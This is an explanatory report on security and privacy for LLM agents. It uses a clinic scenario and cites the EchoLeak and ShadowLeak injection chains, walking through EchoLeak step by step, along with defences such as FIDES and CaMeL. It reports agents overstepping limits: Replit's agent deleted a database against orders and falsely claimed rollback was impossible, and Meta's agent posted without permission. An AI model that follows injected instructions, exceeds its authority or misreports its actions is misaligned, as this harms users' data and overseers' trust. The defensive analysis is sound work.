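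In the property rule, "authorised" should mean more than allowed by the agent's credentials. The Replit agent's credentials let it delete the database, but the deletion still seems unauthorised, because Lemkin had forbidden changes and the agent had no authority of its own. If a clinic manager who is entitled to clear the database mistakenly told the agent to do so, the deletion would be a problem for the clinic but not an integrity failure.

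### Four words that answer different questions

People often treat security, safety, reliability and misuse as alternatives, as if each incident had to be one of them. It is easier to use them as answers to separate questions:

- Security: did the failure break a stated promise of confidentiality, integrity or availability?
- Safety: did the system cause unacceptable harm, or could it have?
- Reliability: did the system fail to do its job correctly under ordinary conditions?
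- Misuse: did someone with legitimate access use the system for a harmful or forbidden purpose?

The wrong dose is a failure of both reliability and safety. An unprompted deletion is a failure of security and reliability, and also of safety if a doctor can no longer see a patient's allergies. The poison example is misuse, which NIST treats as a separate category, and it may also be a safety failure.

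*AI Safety vs. AI Security* also applies the term "misuse" to a user who relies in good faith on incorrect medical advice, which would not be misuse under the definitions above.

The questions also don't rank incidents by severity. The wrong dose isn't a security failure under the property rule, but it may still be the most dangerous of the four failures.

### Why intent is a poor first test

Suppose the clinic's receptionist arrives on Monday and finds the appointment book empty. The log shows that the agent called the deletion tool at 3 a.m. The developer on call can't tell whether an email prompted the deletion, but doesn't need to know that to take the first steps, which are to stop the agent, save the logs and restore the backup. If the clinic's procedure requires the developer to decide first whether this was an attack, they have to guess or delay those steps.

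In the Amazon Q case, the uncertainty could have lasted for days. The attacker submitted the malicious code on 13 July, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. If the code had worked, a developer who lost files in between could easily have blamed a mistake by the agent.

Asking the agent why it failed doesn't help much. When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it generated an account of having panicked after its database queries came back empty. That account may be related to what happened inside the model, but the same agent had also generated the false statement about rollback, so investigators should give more weight to logs.

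A person's intent can be unclear even when their actions are known. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed provocative inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Rescorla describes users who make an innocent request, are refused, and try again with a little pressure, perhaps claiming that they will lose their job. These users are trying to get around a control, but few people would call them attackers.

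Under an intent rule, a March 2026 incident at Meta would not have counted as a security failure. An engineer used an AI agent to analyse a question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without permission. Another employee followed its advice, which gave employees without authorisation access to sensitive company and user data. The access lasted nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, or over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing*. Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access, but it rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level. The rating was sensible because unauthorised people had access to the data, and Meta could not have known at the start that none of them would take it.

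The most practical objection to an intent rule is that the same missing permission check often allows both accidents and attacks. Replit's agent could delete live data because nothing separated it from the live database. A hostile instruction in a file the agent read could have caused the same deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent connects to a development database, and the published application uses a separate one. This protects live data from both an agent's mistake and an attacker's instruction, without anyone having to work out which occurred.

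According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 when it decided to delete and recreate a system. Amazon instead blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon meant this as a defence of its AI tools, but it is also a good argument for the property rule, because it implies that the access settings needed fixing regardless of what had used them.

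Rescorla's advice on agents follows the same reasoning. Designers should assume that the model is as malicious as possible and limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. This assumption covers dishonest providers, prompt injections and honest mistakes.

### Why intent still matters

Accidents and attacks still differ, because attackers adapt. Qi and colleagues note that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it.

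Let *p(x)* be the probability that the clinic's agent deletes the database when it receives input *x*. The accident rate is the average of *p(x)* over the inputs that patients and staff normally send. The risk from an attacker depends on the maximum of *p(x)* over every input the attacker can get into the prompt. The average can be tiny while the maximum is close to 1. Qi and colleagues find the same contrast in model training, where safety work usually minimises an average loss and security work tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause.

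If the clinic runs 10,000 ordinary sessions and sees no deletions, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate in such sessions is below 3 in 10,000. That bound doesn't apply to *p(x)* for an email that an attacker has spent a week refining, because the sample contained no such email. An attacker can also send many emails. If each one independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 emails have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

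A clinic that treated every deletion as a random fault might therefore measure a very low rate and stop investigating. When setting priorities, it is more useful to ask whether someone could cause a deletion on purpose than whether someone did. The team can often answer the first question on the first day by checking whose text reaches the agent and which tools the agent can call.

Conversely, Qi and colleagues warn that people who think mainly about determined attackers may neglect simple measures that an attacker could get around. For example, an attacker might trick a receptionist into clicking "yes" on a confirmation box before a bulk deletion, but the box would still prevent many accidents. Likewise, a filter that fails against skilled jailbreakers may work well for people who never try to defeat it, so the clinic should measure how well it works for each group.

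### Recording the property and the cause separately

The clinic can keep what is useful in both approaches with a rule like this:

A failure is a security failure if it breaks a stated promise of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the cause. The incident record has separate fields for the broken promise and the cause. The cause field stays "unknown" until someone has evidence for "attack", "accident" or "misuse".

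Two more fields are worth adding, one for harm to people and one for whether an outsider could trigger the failure deliberately. On Monday morning, the record for the empty appointment book would list a failure of integrity and availability of appointments, with an unknown cause and 60 patients affected. It would also note that an outsider could trigger the failure, because the agent reads incoming email.

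If the developer later finds a hostile email in the logs, they change the cause to "attack". The clinic then has extra work, such as searching other mailboxes for the same message and checking whether any data left its systems. If there was no such email, the developer changes the cause to "accident", and the team investigates why the agent called the tool. In both cases, the clinic should remove the agent's ability to delete appointments in bulk.

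Under this rule, the wrong-dose case goes to whoever is responsible for clinical safety, perhaps a pharmacist. The poison case is recorded as misuse that breaks no promise, unless the clinic has promised that its guardrail will work. Companies differ on whether to accept such reports as vulnerabilities.

The rule gives the security team more work, because it now owns accidents that an intent rule would have left with the developers. It also creates arguments about who owns an incident. A security engineer can remove a permission but may not know why the model misbehaved, and the developer who does know may not think like an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* recommends teams that combine AI developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. A clinic with two developers can't assemble such a team, but it can name one person to own each incident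 until the cause is known and decide in advance who takes over afterwards.

Prevention takes staff time as well. After its December disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. If the clinic did the same, reviewing 40 changes a week at 15 minutes each would take ten hours. That is a lot for two developers, so they might require review only for changes that could delete or expose patient records.

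An investigator usually needs the text that went into the prompt to tell an injection from an accident, but a clinic with zero data retention has asked its provider not to store that text. Unless the clinic keeps its own logs, some causes will stay "unknown" permanently. It could keep logs for a short period and restrict who can open them, but they would be another asset to protect.

There may be pressure to fill in that field anyway. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law, a company could be liable for harm its model causes if it has no guardrails, but might escape liability if users bypassed good ones. The law is unsettled, but this possibility gives the company a reason to prefer the word "attack". It would be wise to have someone other than the agent's builder approve the entry.

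## Defining security by asset, authority and boundary

The clinic's rule for recording incidents depends on stated promises, so someone has to write them down. It helps to do this in a fixed order, starting with the assets, then the principals, then what each principal may read or cause, and finally which component enforces this. Suppose the clinic also wants the assistant to answer incoming email, so that patients can move appointments without signing in.

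1. **Assets.** "Patient records" is too broad an entry. The same test result can sit in the database, a prompt, a saved memory and a log, and each copy needs its own protection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a defence against memorization does nothing about a search tool that opens too many files. Answering email also adds a power to protect, which is sending messages from the clinic's address.
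2. **Principals.** These are the patients, receptionists, doctors, the clinic itself, the model's provider and anyone who can email the clinic. It is easy to forget the last group because its members have no account. The assistant is not on the list, because it acts only on other people's authority. The clinic should also say how it recognises each principal, since a name at the bottom of an email doesn't show who sent it.
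3. **Permissions.** One list covers reading and another covers causing. A receptionist may read appointments but not test results. A patient may cause a change to her own appointment, and an unknown sender may cause a reply giving the opening hours. "Cause" is wider than "carry out". If a stranger's email leads the assistant to delete an appointment, the stranger caused the deletion, although the clinic's own software carried it out.
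4. **Enforcement.** Each permission needs a component that refuses forbidden requests. "The booking server rejects a change unless the session belongs to that patient or to a receptionist" names one. "We told the assistant not to" does not. To check an entry, the developers can apply Rescorla's assumption of a malicious model and ask whether the component would still refuse.

The table gives one promise for each asset and property, using the clinic as the example.

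| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Only the patient and named reviewers can read them | Nobody can alter a message or send one in another patient's name | Patients can send requests during agreed hours |
| Retrieved files | A search returns only files that the person asking may open | Only authorised staff can add or change files, and text in a file cannot authorise an action | Doctors can find the right file when they need it |
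| Memory | Notes about one patient never load in another's session | Outside documents cannot plant a lasting instruction | The assistant still works if the notes fail to load |
| System prompt | None: patients may read it | Only the clinic's developers can change it | Every session loads the current version |
| Model weights | Only the provider's authorised staff can copy them | The clinic gets the version it tested | The provider gives notice before withdrawing that version |
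| Tool permissions | Passwords and keys never enter a prompt | A tool call has no more authority than the person who asked for it | Staff can use the calendar without the assistant |
| Compute budget | Usually unimportant | Only the clinic can raise the spending limit | One sender cannot use up the day's quota |

The clinic doesn't promise to keep the system prompt confidential because users can often extract it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating prompts as configuration that somebody may recover, and so keeping passwords and private data out of them. If the clinic rents the model, it can't enforce the promises about weights, so those belong in a contract. The list includes the compute budget because of "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone runs up the bill with long prompts or endless tool calls.

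### Why the boundary cannot rest in the model

Writing "the model" in the enforcement column doesn't work. In December 2025, David C explained why by comparing prompt injection with an older problem in databases.

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A badly written search page pastes whatever a visitor types into the command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it, because the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything supplied for the placeholder as a value, so the visitor's text cannot become part of the command.

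The argument then goes as follows:

1. Injection works when a system handles data as if it were an instruction.
2. In SQL the two really are different. An instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A parameterised query enforces that difference.
3. A language model has no equivalent. It takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, and a stranger's email contributes to the prediction in the same way as the clinic's rules.
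4. Filters, special training and markers around outside text all try to add a distinction that the model's design lacks. They can make attacks harder, but there may never be a complete cure.
5. Builders should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model that don't depend on its output.

The step from 3 to 4 is the most open to dispute, because training can teach a model to ignore planted instructions very reliably. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried 949 injected tasks on GPT-5.5 with no outside safeguard, and none of the attacks succeeded. But they warn that this may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark, since adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every frontier model tried. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite a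 study in which attacks got past two combined trained defences every time. Training is worthwhile, but the clinic still needs something else to refuse the request when training fails. If the clinic can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" story about the computer company Tymshare.

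Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

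According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to keep them apart. It needed the company's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but the operating system only checked whether the compiler could write to the file.

Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. This helped until some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only there. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so knowing its name would not have been enough to send the output there.

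The clinic's assistant acts with the clinic's authority and takes in text from patients, doctors and strangers. A developer could rewrite Tymshare's compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each file, but the assistant is an inherently confusable deputy because a language model can't reliably report which sentence in its prompt led to a tool call.

Capabilities still help if the surrounding software controls them. When patient A signs in, the application can create a reference to A's appointments and give the calendar tool only that reference. The tool then can't cancel B's appointment, whatever the model generates, but it could still cancel A's because A's session has that authority.

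David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could do only what the clinic would let a stranger do.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain internal data through it by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who has no account and can't query Copilot. The employee only has to use Copilot in the ordinary way. The data moved as follows:

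1. The outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. Anyone may email an employee.
2. The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. It had permission to read the employee's mail.
3. Copilot took sensitive details from internal material. The employee was allowed to see that material, so Copilot was too.
4. Copilot put the details into a web address in its reply. The employee was entitled to read everything in the reply.
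5. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, by way of a Microsoft service on its list of approved sites.
6. The Microsoft service passed the request on to the outsider's server, which received the details as part of the address.

Confidentiality failed even though each component used access it legitimately had. Under a definition that only lists what each component may open, this would not count as a failure. The clinic needs a definition under which no part of a patient's record may reach a person who isn't entitled to read it, by any route, including a web address that software contacts automatically.

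Microsoft had one filter that looked for injected instructions and another that removed outside links from replies, but the attack got past both. The list of approved sites worked as specified, since the Microsoft service was on it. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the problem and said that no customers had been affected. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss blamed agents' use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

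Reddy and Gujral recommend a hard separation between outside and inside text, and suggest wrapping outside text in tags with an instruction to the model never to obey it. That would probably stop some attacks. But the separation isn't a hard one, because it works only if the model follows the instruction, so tagging is one of the methods in step 4 of David C's argument.

EchoLeak is one of several similar flaws. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for systems that combine private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so an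 employer's own monitoring might not detect it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reports another Copilot flaw a year after EchoLeak, though this one required the victim to click a link.

### Noninterference

Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have been able to state precise guarantees about whole paths using noninterference, which compares two runs of the same system.

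Let *s* be the secret input, such as patient records, and *u* the untrusted input, such as email from strangers. Everything else, including the clinic's instructions, stays fixed. Let *out(s, u)* be everything an outsider can observe, and *act(s, u)* the consequential actions the system takes, such as changing an appointment or sending data.

- Confidentiality: *out(s₁, u) = out(s₂, u)* for all *s₁*, *s₂* and *u*. Two runs that differ only in secret input must look the same to an outsider.
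- Integrity: *act(s, u₁) = act(s, u₂)* for all *s*, *u₁* and *u₂*. Two runs that differ only in untrusted input must cause the same consequential actions.

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. The equations therefore have to compare the probabilities of observations, which must stay the same when the secret changes.

EchoLeak fails both tests, and a tester can show this without knowing which component was at fault. If the tester changes a figure in an internal file and repeats the attack, the outsider's server receives a different address, which violates the first equation. If the tester removes the instructions from the email, no data goes out, which violates the second.

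Strict noninterference also forbids most of what the clinic wants. Suppose a patient emails, "Is anything free on Thursday? If so, please move my appointment." The reply depends on the appointment book, which is secret, so it breaks the first equation. The assistant moves the appointment because an email asked it to, which breaks the second. A fixed reply such as "Thank you for your message" would satisfy both equations, but sending it doesn't require a language model.

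In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agents in general. Once an agent had used a tool that may read a secret, strict noninterference would more or less bar it from using any tool with effects that outsiders might see.

### Writing the exceptions down

The usual solution is to keep the rule and state the exceptions. Declassification is permission to release some secret information, and endorsement is permission to let some untrusted information influence an action. Let *f(s)* be the part of the secret that the clinic agrees to release, and *g(u)* the part of the untrusted input that it agrees to act on. The promises become:

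- If *f(s₁) = f(s₂)*, then *out(s₁, u) = out(s₂, u)*.
- If *g(u₁) = g(u₂)*, then *act(s, u₁) = act(s, u₂)*.

For the appointment email, *f(s)* could be the list of free slots, and *g(u)* could be the requested date and the sender's identity, which the clinic has verified. This lets the assistant answer the patient. A tester can change another patient's diagnosis and check that the reply stays the same. The tester can also add "delete all Friday appointments" to the email without changing the date, and check that the assistant still takes the same actions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) bases its tests for agents on the same idea, with a function that defines which leaks are allowed.

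A stated exception can still cause harm. Someone who asks about every day of the month will learn how busy the clinic is. And if a model extracts the date, hidden text in the email could make it extract the wrong one. The assistant would then move the right patient's appointment to the wrong day, which is much less harmful than emptying the appointment book.

*Declassification* (2009), a review of research on releasing secrets, sorts exceptions by what a system releases, who releases it, where and when. A rule such as "the assistant may share information when necessary" specifies none of these. The clinic could instead write: "The booking service may send the free slots for one requested day to the address on the patient's file, in reply to a verified message from that address." *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, uses even narrower exceptions. Each permission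 covers one release of one exact text to one recipient, so a changed text needs a new permission.

### FIDES

Information-flow control is a way to enforce such rules while a program runs. The software labels each piece of data, and anything made from that data inherits the label. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used this method to build an agent called FIDES, whose labels record who may read the data and whether it came from a trusted source.

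When an application combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. If the patient, her doctor and reception may read one note, and the patient, her doctor and the cardiologist may read another, then only the patient and her doctor may read a summary of both. If either note came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the effect, because a hijacked agent still can't send a record to an unauthorized recipient. A developer can require either policy or both, depending on the tool.

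With labels alone, the agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it read an email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their text in a variable.
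2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers yes or no to whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planning model sees only that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, which also stays hidden.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the name of the variable that holds the form.

A hostile email could produce a false meeting, but a one-bit answer, yes or no, is too small to carry an instruction to the planning model. Strictly speaking, the answer is still untrusted, so the developer has to allow it as an exception.

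Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Against a basic GPT-4o agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. With the checks on, no attack violated the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
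| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four areas, the basic agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks without protection, and FIDES completed about 50% with it. With the checks but without FIDES's variables, the basic agent would have completed about 42%. Stronger models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, for example, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

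Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first policy forbids. How much the clinic would lose would depend on how many of its tasks are of this kind. FIDES is well suited to "Email me the times of my appointments" but not to "Do whatever the cardiologist's letter recommends", because the second request requires the agent to follow instructions in a document.

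AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reached zero by inspecting the disputed cases across all the agents and excluding three kinds: attacks that the checks had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did. The last kind would matter to the clinic. If hidden text in a letter changes the dose in a summary, no action is unauthorised and no secret leaks, but the patient may take the wrong number of tablets. To prevent that, the clinic would need another promise, such as showing doses only from the prescription database.

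FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. It tracks data that the agent copies or processes, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the assistant emails a specialist pharmacy only when a test is positive, the pharmacy would learn the result even if the email contained only the patient's name.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a related system, CaMeL, in spring 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools without access to outside text, while a quarantined model with no tools processes that text.

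According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Debenedetti's team found a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. A user might ask the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model writes the plan without seeing the notes, so text in them can't change the plan. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and hidden text there can make it return the attacker's address, so that the assistant follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

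In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program reaches the command to send the document, these records show that the address came from the notes. If the address isn't already trusted under the policy, the interpreter can stop and ask the user.

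CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in that it fixes its plan before it reads any data. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. FIDES can read hidden text and change its plan, but it is then allowed to take fewer actions.

Debenedetti's team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and they may tire of approving requests and start to say yes to everything. *SPA* (2026), which presents a later agent design, similarly notes that when a system has rules for individual tools, its guarantee depends on every rule being correct and complete.

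In later tests, reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a loss even without such checks. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Much of that loss occurs because the model has to write the program before seeing the data.

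### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL may not label the marker as secret, even though "yes" reveals that the balance is high. They showed too that if CaMeL retries a blocked program, an attacker could learn a little from each attempt until they recover the whole secret.

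LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof allows for small leaks through whether a program finishes. Endorsements are explicit commands that a reviewer can find. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. That is a much better tradeoff between usefulness and security than CaMeL's with the checks on, though banking is only one of AgentDojo's four areas.

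Splitting the work between several agents creates another gap. One of the clinic's agents might read email and ask a second agent to update the calendar. If the first agent pastes part of an email into its request, the second receives a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can defeat CaMeL even when every agent uses it. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. The average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the separate channels reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

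Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, think that figures like these exaggerate how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. Earlier studies made the protected agent work without human help, but compared it with an unprotected agent whose user would, in practice, have to approve every important action. When they counted only tasks that each agent could finish without approval, the protected agents were more useful. A basic agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and their new agent, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

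PRUDENTIA takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each action, so an email with ten tasks requires one question instead of ten. That one answer matters more, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction lifts the protection for everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that the user would spot and stop malicious actions.

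*Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, shows how much can depend on the user who approves an agent's requests. Agents completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when someone was available to approve requests, but 58.8% when the system refused every request. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, the first request for approval concerned the attack itself.

A clinic with two developers probably won't build any of these systems, but it can borrow the principle. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper whose patterns stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The clinic could give incoming email to a model that has no tools and can return only "move", "cancel" or "other", plus a date. Ordinary code would then verify the sender, check the calendar and fill in a standard reply. A hostile email could at most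 move or cancel an appointment belonging to the patient whose address it came from. Requests that don't fit this format, such as "any afternoon after my scan, unless my daughter is at school", would have to wait for a receptionist.

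## Defining privacy separately from confidentiality

The clinic's promises so far cover who may learn something, who may change it and when people can use it. They apply in the same way to any asset, whether a diagnosis or a spending limit. Privacy concerns only information about people, but handling that information properly can involve more than controlling who has access.

Confidentiality can therefore fail without any loss of privacy. If the assistant shows a visitor the discount that the clinic negotiated on blood-test kits, it leaks a business secret but no personal information. *Position*, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, lists a real case of this kind, in which Samsung employees leaked proprietary data through ChatGPT.

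Privacy can also fail while confidentiality holds. Suppose Dana, a clinic receptionist, gives her employer a letter saying she is being treated for depression and sees a therapist on Thursdays. Her manager approves sick pay, so the manager's account can open the letter. The manager asks the assistant, "Why are we short on Thursdays?" The assistant retrieves the letter and replies that Dana has depression. Every permission check worked, but the manager learned Dana's diagnosis by asking about the rota.

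Even public information can raise a privacy problem. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name as a security question when people forget their passwords. Anyone could have read that page, but few people would have found the name without the tool.

### The sale of Character.AI

Users' privacy can be seriously at risk even when nobody has broken into a system, as in a 2026 dispute involving Character.AI. The service lets people chat with AI characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The company behind it went bankrupt and put users' chats up for sale along with other assets.

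In November, Character.AI signed a contract to sell the app, the models, the brand and the chats for $10 million to a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the data to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules after that.

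Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address. Character.AI had said in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The proposed terms would allow the buyer to refuse deletion requests and resell the data.

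Users may have believed they had an even stronger promise. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes what a therapist character told two consumer groups that were testing it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A model generated that sentence without a lawyer's approval, but a distressed user could easily have relied on it.

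In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. It denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, saying that the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general said that the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

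If the court approves the sale, the buyer becomes an authorised reader of the chats, so the sale would not breach confidentiality as defined earlier. The attorneys general object that people confided in one company because of its promises, and the buyer may receive their chats without being bound by them. The company's argument for continuity also has some merit, since shutting the service down would take chat histories away from users who want them. Asking each user for consent would respect both groups, but the contract's consent clause would let the parties proceed without asking.

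In threat models for generative AI, "privacy" has at least four meanings: control of access to personal data, limits on what a model reveals about its training records, contextual integrity, and duties under data protection law.

### Control of access to personal data

Access control is confidentiality applied to information about people, so the methods from the previous section apply directly. It is the easiest of the four to test, for example by using the invented diagnosis in patient B's record.

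Failures of this kind still happen at large companies. Mireshghallah and Li mention a flaw in Meta's chatbot, reported in July 2025, that let users see other people's prompts and the replies. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an open DeepSeek database with over a million lines of logs, including chat history. At least 370,000 Grok conversations also became searchable online after users pressed a share button. This case is harder to classify because the users had chosen to share the conversations, but probably not to make them searchable.

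An access rule usually specifies who can read a file but not whom the file describes, and that person may not have an account. If a patient types, "My sister is drinking again, could that affect my results?", the sister is a bystander who has never used the assistant. A rule that lets patients manage their own chats gives her no control over the information about her.

The clinic could make its access rules depend on the reader's purpose, so that a manager may read health letters only when deciding on sick pay. Dana's case would then count as an access failure. But the software would need to detect which task the manager is doing, which is difficult when the chat box accepts any question.

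### What a model reveals about its training records

Machine learning researchers want to know what an outsider can learn about the training data by studying or querying the finished model.

A model has memorized a record if someone can extract the record, or a fact specific to it, from the model because the record was in the training data. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers test for this by planting canaries, which are unusual invented samples, and then trying to extract them. For example, the clinic could add "Ines Okafor's locker code is 73052291" to a training set. There are 100 million possible eight-digit codes, so if the model later completes the sentence correctly, it is almost certainly not by chance.

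The same survey cites theoretical work by Feldman showing that a model may have to memorize some rare cases to perform well when its data contains many of them. For example, the record of a clinic's only patient with a rare disease may be the most useful one for learning about the disease and also the easiest one to trace back to her.

Checking for exact copies is not enough. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that models can slightly alter memorized text so that it looks new but has the same content. A filter for Ines's sentence would miss "Ines opens her locker with 7305, then 2291." *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) notes that models also memorize links between a person and an attribute, such as Ines and her diagnosis, without keeping any particular sentence. It adds that recovering little of this information directly doesn't show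 that it is gone. Later training can change what people can elicit, so the clinic should repeat its tests whenever it updates a model.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, or knows enough to reconstruct it, and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. One method is to check whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar text that was not in the training data. A correct guess may be harmless if the model was trained on much of the web, but if a clinic trained it only on letters to HIV patients, a correct guess reveals that the person has HIV.

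The risk depends heavily on the stage of training. Mireshghallah and Li consider it overrated for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large and varied body of text and sees most of it only a few times. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set, usually with more repetition. They cite work in which fine-tuning typically raised memorization rates from 0–5% to 60–75%. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on 3,000 of its own letters therefore faces a greater risk than one that only rents a model.

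### Differential privacy

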